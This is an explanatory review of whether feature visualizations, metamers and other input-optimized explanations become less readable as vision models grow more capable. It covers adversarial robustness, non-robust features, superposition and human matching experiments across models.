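# Do explanations made by optimizing inputs become less meaningful to people as AI models grow more capable?

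## What input-optimized explanations are and what the question asks

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "bell pepper", by passing numbers through layers of simple units. Training sets its weights, the numbers that determine how strongly each unit responds to the units before it. Networks of useful size have millions of weights or more, and a person can learn almost nothing by reading them. Researchers therefore look for indirect evidence of what a network has learned, for example by searching for inputs that produce a particular response.

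To make an input-optimized explanation, a computer adjusts pixels, sound or text until a fixed model meets a chosen objective. Someone then shows the result to people as evidence about the model. The result can be a recognizable picture of feathers or fur, or it can look like television static. The question is whether static-like results become the norm as models grow more capable, and whether adversarial training, which makes models more resistant to small deceptive changes to their inputs, makes the results recognizable again.

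An easier way to find out what excites a unit is to search a dataset for natural exemplars, the real inputs that activate it most. The reason to synthesize inputs instead is that a dataset holds only what somebody happened to collect. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) point out in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* that the most informative image for a unit may not be in the dataset, and that a photograph of a bird on a branch doesn't show whether the unit responds to the bird or the branch. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) argue in *Feature Visualization* that optimization can separate the causes of a response from the things that merely accompany them. In a debugging exercise in their survey, Nguyen and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs with scrambled color channels, imitating a software bug that accuracy scores might easily miss. The synthesized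 images came out in the scrambled colors, whereas the original photographs would have shown no sign of the bug.

### The procedure, step by step

Take a trained network and freeze its weights, written θ. Choose a number to increase, say the activation a(x) of one unit when the input is the image x. Start with x as random noise. Then compute the derivative of a(x) with respect to every pixel, which gives, for each pixel, how much the activation would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. Training uses the same calculus to change the weights; here the weights stay put and the image changes:

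x ← x + ε · ∂a(x)/∂x

The researcher picks a small step size ε by trial and error. They then repeat the update until the activation passes a threshold or a set number of steps is reached (Olah and colleagues used 2,560 steps for most of their images). This is called gradient ascent on the input. To make a number smaller, the researcher subtracts the gradient instead of adding it.

The other explanations in this family come from the same loop with a different objective.

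| Explanation | What changes | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualization | an image x | maximize a(x) |
| Metamer | an image or sound x | minimize ‖φ(x) − φ(x₀)‖ |
| Counterfactual image | an altered copy x′ of an image x₀ | minimize λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x₀, x′) |
| Distilled data | a few synthetic examples s | minimize ℓ(D; θ₀ − η · ∇ℓ(s; θ₀)) |
| Optimized prompt | a prompt p | minimize the average of loss(M(p + x), y) |

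In a feature visualization, a(x) can be the activation of one unit, a whole channel (the same feature detector applied at every position in the image) or an output class. Most versions also subtract a penalty for unnatural-looking images, called a prior.

A model metamer is an input optimized to match a model's response to another input, rather than to maximize a response. The term comes from the study of perception, where metamers are physically different stimuli that people cannot tell apart. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) record the activations φ(x₀) that a natural image or sound x₀ produces at one stage of a model. They then adjust white noise until its activations at that stage are nearly the same. In the models they studied, later stages receive only what earlier stages pass on,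 so their activations match too, as does the model's final label.

The formula for counterfactuals comes from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), a paper about automated decisions on people, but it applies to pixels too. The first term pulls the model's output f(x′) toward a target y′, such as a different class. The second term, a distance d, keeps the altered input close to the original. Raising λ in stages forces the output to the target.

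Distilled data fits this family more loosely. *Dataset Distillation* (Wang, Torralba and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to optimize a few synthetic images to stand in for a full training set. If a network starts with weights θ₀, one training step on the synthetic images s changes its weights to θ₀ − η · ∇ℓ(s; θ₀), where ℓ is the error and η is the step size. The images are optimized to reduce the updated network's error on the real data, so the gradient for the pixels must be computed through the training step. The resulting images are evidence about how a network learns, more than about what any unit in a trained network detects.

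When the optimized input is a prompt, the frozen model M is a language model, and the loop adjusts a block of numbers p that goes in front of every input x so that M returns the right answer y. *Prompt Waywardness* (Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) studies these continuous prompts, which consist of vectors rather than words. To read one, a person must first replace each vector with the nearest word in the model's vocabulary, and the objective doesn't ensure that the replacement keeps the meaning.

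### Adversarial perturbations and adversarial training

Start the loop from a real photograph, aim it at a wrong label, and it tends to finish almost where it began. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change r to an image x that would make a classifier f return a chosen label l:

minimize ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l

They found such a change for every image they tried on every network they studied, and the altered images were hard to tell from the originals. The image classifier AlexNet labelled one set of the altered images "ostrich". An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberately chosen change like this, which alters the model's output while people see little or no difference. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a 2020 review by Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, describes a second common form, in which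 an attacker sets a maximum size ε for the change and seeks the one within that limit that most increases the model's error, rather than the smallest change that works.

The adversarial formula resembles the counterfactual row of the table because both keep an input close to where it started while requiring a new answer. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* describes the adversarial version as "a counterfactual by a different name". The search does not account for whether a person can learn anything from looking at the change, which depends on the choice of distance and on the model. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, use one framework both to visualize features and to generate adversarial examples. The framework covers convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, and vision transformers, which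 cut the image into patches and relate the patches to one another.

Adversarial training puts this search inside the training of the network. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as a min-max problem:

minimize over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

For a training image x with label y, the inner search looks for the change δ that most increases the loss L, which measures the network's error. δ must stay within an allowed set S, which typically limits each pixel to a small change. The search repeatedly takes a gradient step on the pixels and, if the result is outside S, moves it back in. The outer optimization then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered image. The inner search is therefore also input optimization, so an adversarially trained network is trained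 throughout on images made by a procedure very similar to the one that later makes its explanations.

The result is adversarial robustness, which always refers to a stated type and size of perturbation and is usually partial. Mądry and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Their best network was right 46% of the time under an iterative attack with full access to its weights.

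### From Erhan's doubt to readable pictures

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) introduced this method, under the name activation maximization, in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. They worked with handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels and patches of natural images of 12 × 12. To their surprise, most of the nine random starting points they tried for a unit led to roughly the same pattern, and some third-layer units trained on digits produced shapes resembling digits. At 20 × 20 pixels the agreement broke down. They suspected that the method had worked only because the data were simple, and thought it "perhaps unrealistic" to expect a simple picture of a higher-layer unit as images grew larger, though they still had hope for convolutional networks. Their doubt was about larger and more complex images, not larger or more accurate models, but the two tend to increase together,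 which is partly why the present question is hard to settle.

Erhan's doubt proved about half right. Later work did produce readable pictures of higher-layer units on large images, but these depend on constraints that people add to the search, and some units have no simple picture. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) credits the technique to Erhan and notes that Le and colleagues had since used it to visualize what a deep network trained without labels had learned about whole classes of image. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) added several new constraints because earlier versions had given less recognizable images. In 2017 Olah and colleagues published a picture for every channel of GoogLeNet, a classifier trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet. They wrote that optimizing an image without constraints yields mostly noise, closely related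 to adversarial examples, and that the field's notable papers usually had a way of constraining the search as a main point. They also found units that no single picture could represent, including one that responded to cats, foxes and cars.

### What "meaningful" and "capable" can mean

Arguments about whether these inputs are becoming less meaningful often conflate properties that need separate tests. An input is recognizable if people can name what it shows. Feather and colleagues test this for images by asking people to sort metamers into 16 categories. An input is useful for prediction if seeing it helps people predict how the model will respond to a new input. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020), participants study reference images for a channel and then choose which of two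 photographs activates it strongly. Guessing would be right half the time.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and contrasts it with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. On this view, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because it gives readers no reason to doubt it. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) turn this idea into a criterion in *Don't trust your eyes*. They consider a visualization method unreliable if someone can change a unit's visualization without changing the unit's behavior on relevant test data.

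An optimized image can be informative about a model even if people can't recognize what it is meant to show. In an example from their survey, Nguyen and colleagues synthesized images that made an image captioner output "A bird is sitting on a branch". The images showed branches and trees but no birds. They were still a good guide to the model, because when the researchers edited the bird out of a real photograph of a bird on a branch, the captioner still reported one. An image can also be recognizable but unrelated to what the network does. Geirhos and colleagues altered a network so that its visualizations showed the Mona Lisa, while it went on handling natural images almost exactly as before.

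A metamer that looks like noise can still be a valid result, because the model responds to it in nearly the same way as to the photograph it was made to match. How much it reveals about the way the model handles ordinary photographs is a separate question.

"Capable" also has several meanings. A more capable model may have more parameters (also called weights), as when Khashabi and colleagues compare smaller and larger language models. It may have been trained on more data, like the five vision models in a second experiment by Feather and colleagues. Or it may be more accurate on a benchmark such as ImageNet. Larger models are not always more accurate, and a trend in one of these measures may not appear in another. Robustness is distinct from these measures but not independent of them. Mądry and colleagues found that a network needs considerably more capacity to withstand strong attacks than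 to classify unaltered images correctly.

Models are also hard to compare in practice. Nguyen and colleagues warn that networks with different designs, and especially different depths, often need different optimizer settings to produce their best images, and that a prior may suit one network better than another. If a larger model yields an unreadable image where a smaller one yielded a clear one, the cause may be what the larger model has learned, or only that the search was tuned for the smaller model.

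## Theoretical reasons to expect noise, and reasons to expect the opposite

If unreadable images come from the models themselves and not from a badly tuned search, then training must make models respond to patterns that people can't read, and the effect must grow as models improve. One theory is that these patterns come from the data, and another is that they come from how a network packs what it has learned into a limited number of units. There are also arguments that larger models should be easier to read.

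### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

Training rewards a classifier only for correct answers. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, point out that a tail or a pair of ears is no more natural to a classifier than any other pattern that predicts the label equally well. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if its value tends to agree with the label:

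average of y · f(x) > 0

A useful feature is also robust if the agreement survives the most damaging change δ that an adversary may make to each image:

average of [ the minimum over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

Non-robust features help a model classify ordinary photographs, but a change too small for people to notice can make them evidence against the right answer.

To test whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled to people. They perturbed each image slightly until an ordinary classifier assigned it to a chosen target class, then gave it that class's label. A picture that still plainly showed a dog might therefore be labelled "cat". They trained a new classifier on these images and labels and tested it on unmodified, correctly labelled photographs.

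On CIFAR-10, the new classifier was right 63.3% of the time when the targets were random and 43.7% when each class had one fixed wrong target. Guessing would give 10%, and training on the original data gave 95.3%. On Restricted ImageNet, which has fewer, broader classes, the results were 87.9% and 64.4%, compared with 96.6% for the original data. The fixed targets are the stronger test because everything a person can see in the training set points to the wrong answer, so a classifier that had learned only the visible content would have called the dogs in the test set cats. Random targets can leak a little visible information into the new labels.

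Another experiment in the paper is even closer to optimized explanations. Ilyas and colleagues made what are essentially metamers of chosen photographs. They started from an unrelated image instead of noise and changed it until it matched the photograph in a network's last internal representation. With an ordinary network, the results tended to look like the starting image rather than the chosen photograph. Yet a new classifier trained on these images, with the labels of the chosen photographs, did well on ordinary test images. The optimized images therefore contained information about the class in a form that people could not see. When an adversarially trained network was used to make the images, ordinary training on them produced a classifier that was accurate and fairly robust.

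Ilyas and colleagues argue that using a prior to make a feature visualization look natural hides features that the model uses. They conclude that as long as a model relies on non-robust features, its explanations can't be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model, so the remedy has to come from training rather than from a better visualization method.

Their account doesn't cover every adversarial perturbation. Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations from which a new classifier can't learn anything that generalizes, and Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial vulnerability may have other causes too. People may also be able to inspect some non-robust features. *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), by Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, mentions visualizations of useful non-robust features among the results from commentators who replicated and extended the experiments.

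### A worked example with two features

Suppose a classifier must separate two equally common classes using two measurements of an image. "Shape" is a large-scale property that people see easily. "Speckle" is a faint pixel-level pattern in which nobody notices a change of 0.2. The first class averages 1 for shape and 0.1 for speckle, and the second averages −1 for shape and −0.1 for speckle. Within each class, the two measurements are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 for shape and 0.05 for speckle.

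For shape, each class average lies one standard deviation from the midpoint between them, so a classifier that uses shape alone is right about 84% of the time. Speckle differs much less between the classes, but it also varies much less within them. Its class averages lie two standard deviations from the midpoint, so it is the better predictor.

For normal distributions with averages ±μ and a shared covariance matrix Σ, Ilyas and colleagues give the best rule as the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ. When the measurements are independent, this means dividing each average by its variance. The weight for shape is 1/1² = 1 and the weight for speckle is 0.1/0.05² = 40:

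score = 1 · shape + 40 · speckle

The combined classifier is right about 98.7% of the time. But the gradient of its score is (1, 40), so an optimizer that follows the gradient changes speckle forty times as fast as shape. If the optimizer starts at the average of the negative class, where the score is −5, the decision flips once speckle has risen by 0.125 and shape by only 0.003. The image still looks the same to a person. To flip the decision through shape alone, the optimizer would have to change shape by 5 units.

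Now train a linear classifier against an adversary who may change each measurement by up to 0.2. The adversary can pull the average shape of the positive class from 1 down to 0.8, and its average speckle from 0.1 to −0.1, which is exactly where the negative class sits. With weights w₁ for shape and w₂ for speckle, neither of them negative, the average score of the positive class under attack is

0.8 · w₁ − 0.1 · w₂

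Any weight on speckle lowers this average and adds variance besides, so the best choice for w₂ is zero.

| Training | Weights (shape, speckle) | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Angle between the gradient and the line joining the class averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (1, 40) | 98.7% | 8% | 83° |
| Adversarial | (1, 0) | 84% | 79% | 6° |

After ordinary training, the gradient is almost at right angles to the line between the two class averages, whereas after adversarial training it nearly follows that line, so optimizing an input toward a class changes it in a way that people can see. Ilyas and colleagues prove a more general, worst-case version of this result for normal distributions. Their version limits the total size of the perturbation, and the weight on faint features shrinks as that limit grows instead of dropping straight to zero.

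An earlier theoretical model shows a similar loss of accuracy. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) consider one strong feature that matches the label with probability p and many weak features that are highly predictive only in combination. They prove that if a classifier is wrong on a fraction δ of ordinary inputs, its accuracy under attack is at most δ · p/(1 − p). With p = 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs can be at most 19% accurate under attack. As accuracy on ordinary inputs approaches 100%, accuracy under attack approaches zero.

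These arguments give a reason to expect larger models to drift toward noise only where models become more accurate by picking up more speckle. Tsipras and colleagues report a result that fits this pattern. Adversarial training could improve accuracy on ordinary images when they trained on few examples, most clearly for handwritten digits, but it reduced accuracy when they used more data. This may be because a model needs a lot of data to make good use of faint features.

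The trade-off also depends on the task. Ilyas and colleagues describe data on which a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but ordinary training finds one that is accurate and not robust. In such cases, the training method causes the unreadable gradients, and removing them doesn't reduce accuracy.

### Superposition as a source of noise

Optimized inputs could look like noise even if every feature in a network made sense to people. The reason is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units. A layer with n units has room for only n directions at right angles to one another. If most features are absent from most inputs, though, the network can store many more by letting their directions overlap slightly. Reading out the strength of feature j then gives

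a_j + Σ a_i (v_i · v_j)

where a_i is the true strength of feature i, v_i is its direction, and the sum runs over all the other features. Researchers call that sum interference. On an ordinary photograph few features are active at once, so interference stays small.

An optimizer is not restricted in this way. Suppose a feature overlaps by 0.05 with each of 200 others. Raising each of those by only 0.1 adds 200 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 1 to the feature's reading. The resulting image contains faint traces of 200 unrelated things and may contain nothing recognizable. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) proposes this as the reason adversarial perturbations look like unstructured noise.

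Gorton and Lewis tested the idea in both directions on toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer increased superposition, and vulnerability to attack rose with it, apart from a dip where the network stored features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced the number of features stored per unit. Nobody knows the true list of features for a real classifier, ResNet18, so they used the error of sparse autoencoders as a proxy for superposition. These auxiliary networks rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few entries from a long learned list. The error was smaller for more robust versions of ResNet18, which they interpret as less superposition. They could not change superposition in ResNet18 directly, so only the toy experiments show that it causes vulnerability.

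Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) had more control in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* because they studied the last step of classification, where a network's weights give the direction for each class. In a synthetic task, all 1,000 of their attacks failed when the layer before the output had as many dimensions as there were classes. When the layer was narrower, the attacks succeeded and closely followed the directions predicted from the overlaps between class directions.

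The researchers then put narrow layers into vision transformers. When these layers forced the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two dimensions, the overlaps between class directions largely predicted how an attack on one class would disturb the others (correlation 0.89). With ten dimensions the correlation fell to 0.16, so interference accounts for much less of an attack's structure when a network has as many dimensions as classes. The researchers conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability.

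Adversarial training doesn't always reduce superposition, either. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) estimate how many features a layer effectively uses from how evenly activity is spread across a sparse autoencoder's features. Adversarial training lowered this number on hard tasks or in networks with limited capacity, but could raise it on simple tasks in networks with spare capacity, even as robustness improved. So if robust networks give clearer images, it can't always be because they store fewer features.

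Non-robust features and superposition may still be parts of one process. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, used the same kind of toy network but chose beforehand which features would be robust, making 30 strong and 70 faint. Adversarial training removed only the 70 faint features at every setting, including two where ordinary training kept all 100. Storing fewer features requires less overlap between them. This shows that the two accounts can be compatible, but the design made the outcome likely because the permitted attack was several times as large as any of the faint features, so they were of little use to a network trained to withstand it.

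### Why larger models might be easier to read

If interference causes the noise, wider models should have less of it. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) finds that, in a toy model of language models, the typical squared overlap between features is inversely proportional to the number of dimensions, so a model four times as wide has a quarter of the squared overlap. The paper proposes this as an important reason why larger language models make smaller errors.

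An optimizer, however, can act on all the overlapping features at once. With m features in d dimensions, the squared overlaps for one feature add up to roughly m/d, so the largest effect an optimizer can achieve by spreading a fixed amount of change over the features grows with the square root of m/d. This maximum stays the same if a model becomes four times as wide and stores four times as many features. Large models still have superposition. Stevinson and colleagues note that the language model Llama 3 8B chooses among more than 128,000 tokens (words and pieces of words) using a representation with 4,096 dimensions.

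A broader argument starts from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that models converge on a shared statistical model of the world as they become more capable. The paper compares 78 vision models by which images each one places closest together. Models that did well on more of the tasks in a benchmark agreed more with one another. In a separate comparison using pictures with captions, language models that predicted text better agreed more with vision models.

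Huh and colleagues expect models' representations to converge because fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, and larger models are more likely to find the best of them. They also argue that networks are biased toward simple solutions, and that this bias grows with model size.

Expecting readable images requires the further assumption that human perception reflects the same world. A capable model's representation should then come to resemble a person's, and inputs optimized on it should start to look right. Huh and colleagues cite some evidence for a resemblance, including studies in which distances between colors in language models mirror the distances people perceive. They also warn that researchers often set out to imitate human reasoning, which could make models more human-like even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. The agreement between language and vision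 models was modest, reaching 0.16 on a scale that runs to 1.

Later work has narrowed the hypothesis. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that wider layers raise some similarity scores even between unrelated representations. Depth also inflates the scores, because researchers often report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of inputs between models and measured how much similarity arises by chance. After the correction, convergence in overall geometry largely disappeared. Different models still placed the same inputs near each other, but at different distances.

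*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that the measures behind this contrast differ in what they compare, as well as in whether they cover near neighbors or the whole space. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) also attributes the conflicting results to differences between the criteria for agreement, and it places those criteria in a single mathematical framework.

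Agreement between models about which inputs are similar is weak evidence that explanations made by optimizing inputs will be readable. The comparisons use natural inputs, and two models can group photographs in the same way even when their gradients point toward changes that look like speckled noise.

Models may even converge on features that people can't see. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on relabeled images made with a ResNet-50. The better a design learned from these images, the more often attacks made for the ResNet-50 also fooled ordinary classifiers of that design. In the toy networks of Stevinson and colleagues, attacks transferred 5% of the time when training let the arrangement of features vary, and 98% of the time when the data forced every network into nearly the same arrangement.

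### Olah's curve

Chris Olah, a co-author of *Feature Visualization*, once drew a curve of how interpretable models are as they get stronger, which both falls and rises. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a post written after long exchanges with him, explains the shape. Very simple models, such as linear regression, are easy to understand. Somewhat stronger models are harder to understand because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use confused substitutes instead. With more capacity, the concepts become crisp, and interpretability rises until about human-level performance. Beyond that point, Olah expected the concepts to stay crisp but become increasingly alien to people.

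Commenting on another post, *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, Olah wrote that he had made the curve for a talk in about 2017 as "a vague intuition", and that people shouldn't take it too seriously. He based it on a few informal observations. A digit classifier with no hidden layer is easy to understand, but one with a single hidden layer is very hard. Large convolutional networks trained on small images are perhaps slightly easier. AlexNet is noticeably clearer, and InceptionV1, a more accurate ImageNet classifier, is clearer still.

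Olah offered several explanations for this pattern besides confused concepts. Because ImageNet is a harder dataset, the clearer models may have overfitted less, meaning that they memorized fewer accidents of their training data. They may also have less superposition, and he noted cases where larger models store fewer features in superposition than smaller ones. Overfitting and superposition might reinforce each other, because a feature that detects one very specific case is rare, and rare features are the easiest to pack together. The pattern might also be limited to vision models, or to the ones he had studied. He suspected a mixture of these causes, with superposition as the main one in language models.

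Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, doubts that the valley exists in language models. In the exchange that prompted the post, he said that one-layer transformers are easier to understand than large ones, whereas tiny image models are very hard to interpret. The post's author replied that this could still fit the curve, because one-layer transformers might sit on the high ground to the left of the valley and today's large models might not have crossed it yet. The reply is consistent, but almost any observation can be made to fit the curve unless someone specifies in advance where a model belongs on the horizontal axis.

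One commenter suggested that the kind of input might explain the difference. Words are discrete and may suit clean procedures, while an image model has to use many of its parameters to turn pixels into anything meaningful. Another proposed changing the vertical axis to how much of a model's ability people can understand in total. A tiny transformer would then score low because it does very little, even though people can understand nearly all of it.

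### What each account predicts

Some accounts are narrower. For example, off-manifold robustness concerns changes that lead away from natural images, and an argument by Khashabi and colleagues concerns depth in language models. The four broader accounts make the following predictions about optimized inputs.

| Account | As models grow or become more accurate | After adversarial training | What a noisy image would reveal |
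|---|---|---|---|
| Non-robust features | Noisier, if the gains in accuracy come from features people can't see | Clearer, often with some loss of accuracy | Features the model uses on ordinary inputs |
| Superposition | Noisier if stored features multiply faster than dimensions, clearer if dimensions multiply faster | Clearer where training reduces interference | Combinations of features that ordinary inputs rarely or never produce |
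| Convergence | Clearer, if the shared representation resembles human perception | No specific prediction | A model that is still weak or too specialized |
| Olah's curve | Noisier, then clearer, then strange again beyond human level | No specific prediction | Confused concepts in a weak model, alien ones in a very strong model |

The last column matters for faithfulness. If non-robust features cause the noise, the noise is good evidence of how the model classifies ordinary photographs, and a method that cleans up the image discards part of the explanation. If interference causes it, the noise is weak evidence of this, and cleaning it up may bring the image closer to what the unit normally detects.

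Comparing models could help separate the two, provided the comparisons don't treat capability as one quantity. If more accurate networks of the same width produced noisier images, that would be evidence for non-robust features as the cause, at least if the networks stored similar numbers of features. If wider networks of the same accuracy produced clearer images, that would point toward superposition.

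## Human experiments on feature visualizations in larger vision models

Most human experiments on this question use a matching task, in which a participant looks at reference images for a unit and picks which of two photographs activates it more. Typically, nine of the references activate the unit very strongly and nine very weakly. The references can be synthetic or natural images, but the two photographs are always natural because the aim is to understand how the unit responds to ordinary inputs. The task tests prediction rather than recognition, since people can match a texture they can't name.

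### The task on GoogLeNet

Borowski and colleagues designed the task for GoogLeNet, the classifier that Olah and colleagues had illustrated channel by channel. In their first experiment, ten people chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic references made by Olah's method and 92% of the time with natural exemplars, which the researchers had included as a simple baseline. People were also more confident with the natural exemplars, and about 3.7 seconds faster when they answered correctly. In a second experiment, 23 people chose correctly 65% of the time with a single synthetic reference and 73% with a single natural one. People who knew about neural networks did no better than people who didn't. People also did barely better on units that Olah and colleagues had singled out as especially interpretable, so an unlucky choice of units doesn't explain the gap.

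Synthetic images might still be better at isolating what causes a response, as Olah and colleagues had argued. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a gray or colored square over a different part. In one copy the square reduced the activation as much as possible, and in the other as little as possible. Participants had to pick the copy that still activated the unit more. This should be easy for someone who knows, for example, that the unit responds to a dog's eye and not to the whole face.

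The experiment recruited 323 crowd workers. They were right 67% of the time with synthetic references, 66% to 67% with natural exemplars and other alternatives, and 60% with no references. The synthetic images therefore helped a little, but no more than photographs did.

### Nine models from 6.8 to 89 million parameters

Both experiments used a single network, so they couldn't show a trend. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel ran the original task on nine networks in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023). They had some reason to hope that scale would make models easier to interpret, because models trained on more data make decisions more like people's, and larger models have more units, so they might need less superposition.

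The networks ranged in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, a more recent convolutional design with 89 million. The others included wider and deeper convolutional networks and two vision transformers. The researchers examined the effect of data by comparing a ResNet-50 trained on about a million ImageNet photographs with one trained on 400 million captioned images, and made the same comparison for a vision transformer. They also included an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to examine robustness.

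The experiment used 84 units drawn at random from each network, and 30 people judged each unit with each kind of reference. Across all conditions, it covered 767 units and collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people. Of those responses, 76,000 passed the quality checks.

With natural exemplars, people scored about 80% on every model, and most differences between models were not statistically significant. No model beat GoogLeNet, and ConvNeXt and the vision transformers did somewhat worse. More training data didn't help overall, although in the two models trained on captioned images, later layers were much easier to interpret than early ones. The effect of more data is also hard to isolate, because the models with more data learned to match images to captions instead of predicting labels.

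Scores were lower with synthetic images than with natural exemplars for every network where the researchers tested both. Scores with synthetic images also fell as network accuracy rose, whereas scores with natural exemplars showed no relation to accuracy. ImageNet accuracy in the experiment ranged from about 60% to 85%. This decline is the most direct human evidence that optimized images become less useful as models improve, but it rests on seven networks that differ in much more than accuracy. The researchers designed the experiment to detect differences of about ten percentage points, so it could easily have missed a smaller effect of model size or training data.

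The effect of robust training is easier to interpret because the robust and ordinary ResNet-50 have the same architecture. Synthetic images of the robust network were significantly more helpful than those of the ordinary one, and more helpful than those of every other network except GoogLeNet. Non-robust features and superposition could both explain this gain. Even so, people did far better on the robust network with natural exemplars than with synthetic images.

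### Harder photographs

The scores so far come from an easy version of the task, in which the two photographs are from the extreme ends of a unit's activation range. Zimmermann and colleagues also tested people on a harder version for the ordinary ResNet-50 and the one trained on captioned images. They kept the same references but used photographs with less extreme activations, starting at the 99th percentile. About 13,000 of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images activate a unit more strongly than a photograph at that percentile, so it is still a strong example by most standards.

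Performance fell almost to chance with synthetic references. It also dropped sharply with natural exemplars, and further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. The easier and harder photographs probably don't represent two different kinds of behavior in a unit, because the activations the researchers plotted tapered off smoothly, with no separate peak at the top. A unit that people understood well in the easy task could still be hard to predict in the harder one.

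This weakens any claim that feature visualizations explain a unit, in small models as well as large ones. People can learn what activates a unit most strongly and still be unable to predict how it responds to most photographs. With natural exemplars, people's more confident answers were more often correct for almost every model, but with synthetic images this was true of two models at most.

### Is the decline in the models or in the method?

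Researchers had developed feature visualization mainly on GoogLeNet, so the warning from Nguyen and colleagues about optimizer settings applies here. In the nine-model experiment, Zimmermann and colleagues found that the best settings could differ even between two units in the same layer, so they tuned the procedure separately for each unit. They searched for the most varied set of images in which every image activated the unit at least as strongly as the strongest photograph, and stopped optimizing once the gradients became small. This makes the images comparable in how strongly they activate a unit, but the method may still work better on some models than others because its priors came from work on GoogLeNet.

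The method didn't produce coherent images for vision transformers. The researchers decided against an alternative for transformers because one of its steps added large-scale noise, which in their view amounted to a random search for activating images. The apparent decline in synthetic scores was therefore observed only in models that aren't transformers.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) partly fills this gap with a similar matching task and MACO, a newer synthesis method. People found a vision transformer significantly harder to interpret than the convolutional networks ResNet50 and VGG16, which didn't differ significantly from each other. Transformers differ from convolutional networks in design as well as capability, so this doesn't show that scale caused the difference.

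GoogLeNet's good result may also be partly due to how the researchers sampled units. Following earlier work, they took GoogLeNet's units only from the last layer of each of its building blocks. In the other convolutional networks, they sampled from a wider range of layers, including normalization layers, which rescale activations.

### Replacing the human raters

The nine-model experiment cost about $12,000, which made it too expensive to repeat for hundreds of models. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) had already proposed replacing people with a computer in the matching task. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) introduced a score computed this way, using DreamSim, a measure of image similarity trained to agree with human judgments.

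Let E⁺ be the strongly activating references and E⁻ the weakly activating ones, and let s(q, E) be the average similarity between a photograph q and the images in a set E. For a strongly activating photograph q⁺ and a weakly activating one q⁻, the estimated probability of a correct choice is

p = σ( α · [ (s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)) − (s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)) ] )

The function σ turns any number into a probability. The probability is high if q⁺ resembles the strong references more than the weak ones and q⁻ does not, or does so by a smaller margin. The researchers fitted only one number, the constant α, using 5% of the units that people had already judged. A unit's final score is the average of p over 20 trials.

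The automated scores correlated with human ones at 0.98 across models and 0.80 across individual units. Because human answers vary randomly, even a perfect measure would reach only about 0.82 for units. The researchers also used the score to pick the 42 easiest and 42 hardest units not yet tested in GoogLeNet and in a ResNet-50, then gave the matching task to 236 people. They did best on the units with high scores and worst on those with low scores.

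They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 models, using natural exemplars as references, and GoogLeNet scored highest. Its earlier result can't be due only to which layers the researchers sampled, because this survey covered almost all of each network's layers. It also can't be due only to tuning, because natural exemplars need none. Average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91 and tended to fall as ImageNet accuracy rose, with a correlation of roughly −0.55. The easiest units were about equally clear in all the models, and the lower-scoring models differed mainly in having a larger share of units near chance.

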